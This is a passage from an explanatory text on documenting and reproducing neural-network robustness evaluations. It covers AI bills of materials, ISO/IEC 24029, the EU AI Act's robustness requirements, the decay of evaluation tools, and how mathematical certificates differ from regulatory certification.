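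A container preserves the libraries but not the graphics card, and the licence for a commercial tool inside it may expire. Evaluators should therefore also keep evidence that others can check without the original software, such as counterexamples and, where the verifier can produce them, proofs that a small separate program can read.

Some of this is impossible for a language model that a company runs on its own servers, because the evaluator has no file to hash and the company may change or withdraw the model. The best substitute is to record the model's full name and version, the date, the sampling settings, the judge's version, and every prompt and reply. Others can then rescore the old replies with a better judge, even if they can't generate new ones.

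### Bills of materials, standards and law

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets, software and tools in an AI system, meant to help auditors and regulators trace where each part came from. Owotogbe and colleagues argue that listing a robustness tool by name isn't enough. They recommend also recording its repository, the commit or release, the date of the run, the framework version, the other libraries, the configuration and any known limitations. The inventory should also state whether the tool was active, they suggest, with the date and the rule used to decide.

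Most of these items appear in the evaluation record above. The inventory doesn't list hardware, seeds, time limits or raw results, although some could count as configuration. Keeping the two documents separate makes sense because an inventory describes a whole system, while an evaluation may produce thousands of results. The inventory can then refer to the evaluation record by its hash.

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of assessment methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. An organisation can show how it applied such a method by keeping a record of the property, the tool, its settings and the results.

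The EU AI Act is less specific about methods. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe a norm, a radius or a minimum robust accuracy, so the evaluator has to justify those choices for the system in question. The act's technical documentation requirements are closer to an evaluation record, since they cover test procedures, data, metrics, and dated and signed test reports. The duties start on different dates for different kinds of high-risk system, so the current consolidated text is a safer reference than the version adopted in 2024.

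Because systems must perform consistently over their lifecycle, the tools used to evaluate them need maintenance. If a provider retrains a model every few months, each version needs a new evaluation with tools that still run. By the study's estimate, half of the attack libraries and similar tools become inactive within about three and a half years, which is shorter than the life of many products.

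Regulators and mathematicians use the word "certificate" for different things. A mathematical certificate guarantees that a particular network's answer won't change within a given radius of a particular input. Regulatory certification is official approval of a product or system for a stated purpose, and it can depend on documentation, human oversight and quality management as well as test results. Mathematical certificates may serve as evidence for such an approval. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods in 2023, which Ladner and colleagues cite. But neither kind of certification implies the other, and an approved system may have no mathematically certified inputs. Retraining the network invalidates all its mathematical certificates, while the law and the terms of the approval determine whether a regulator must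 review the system again.
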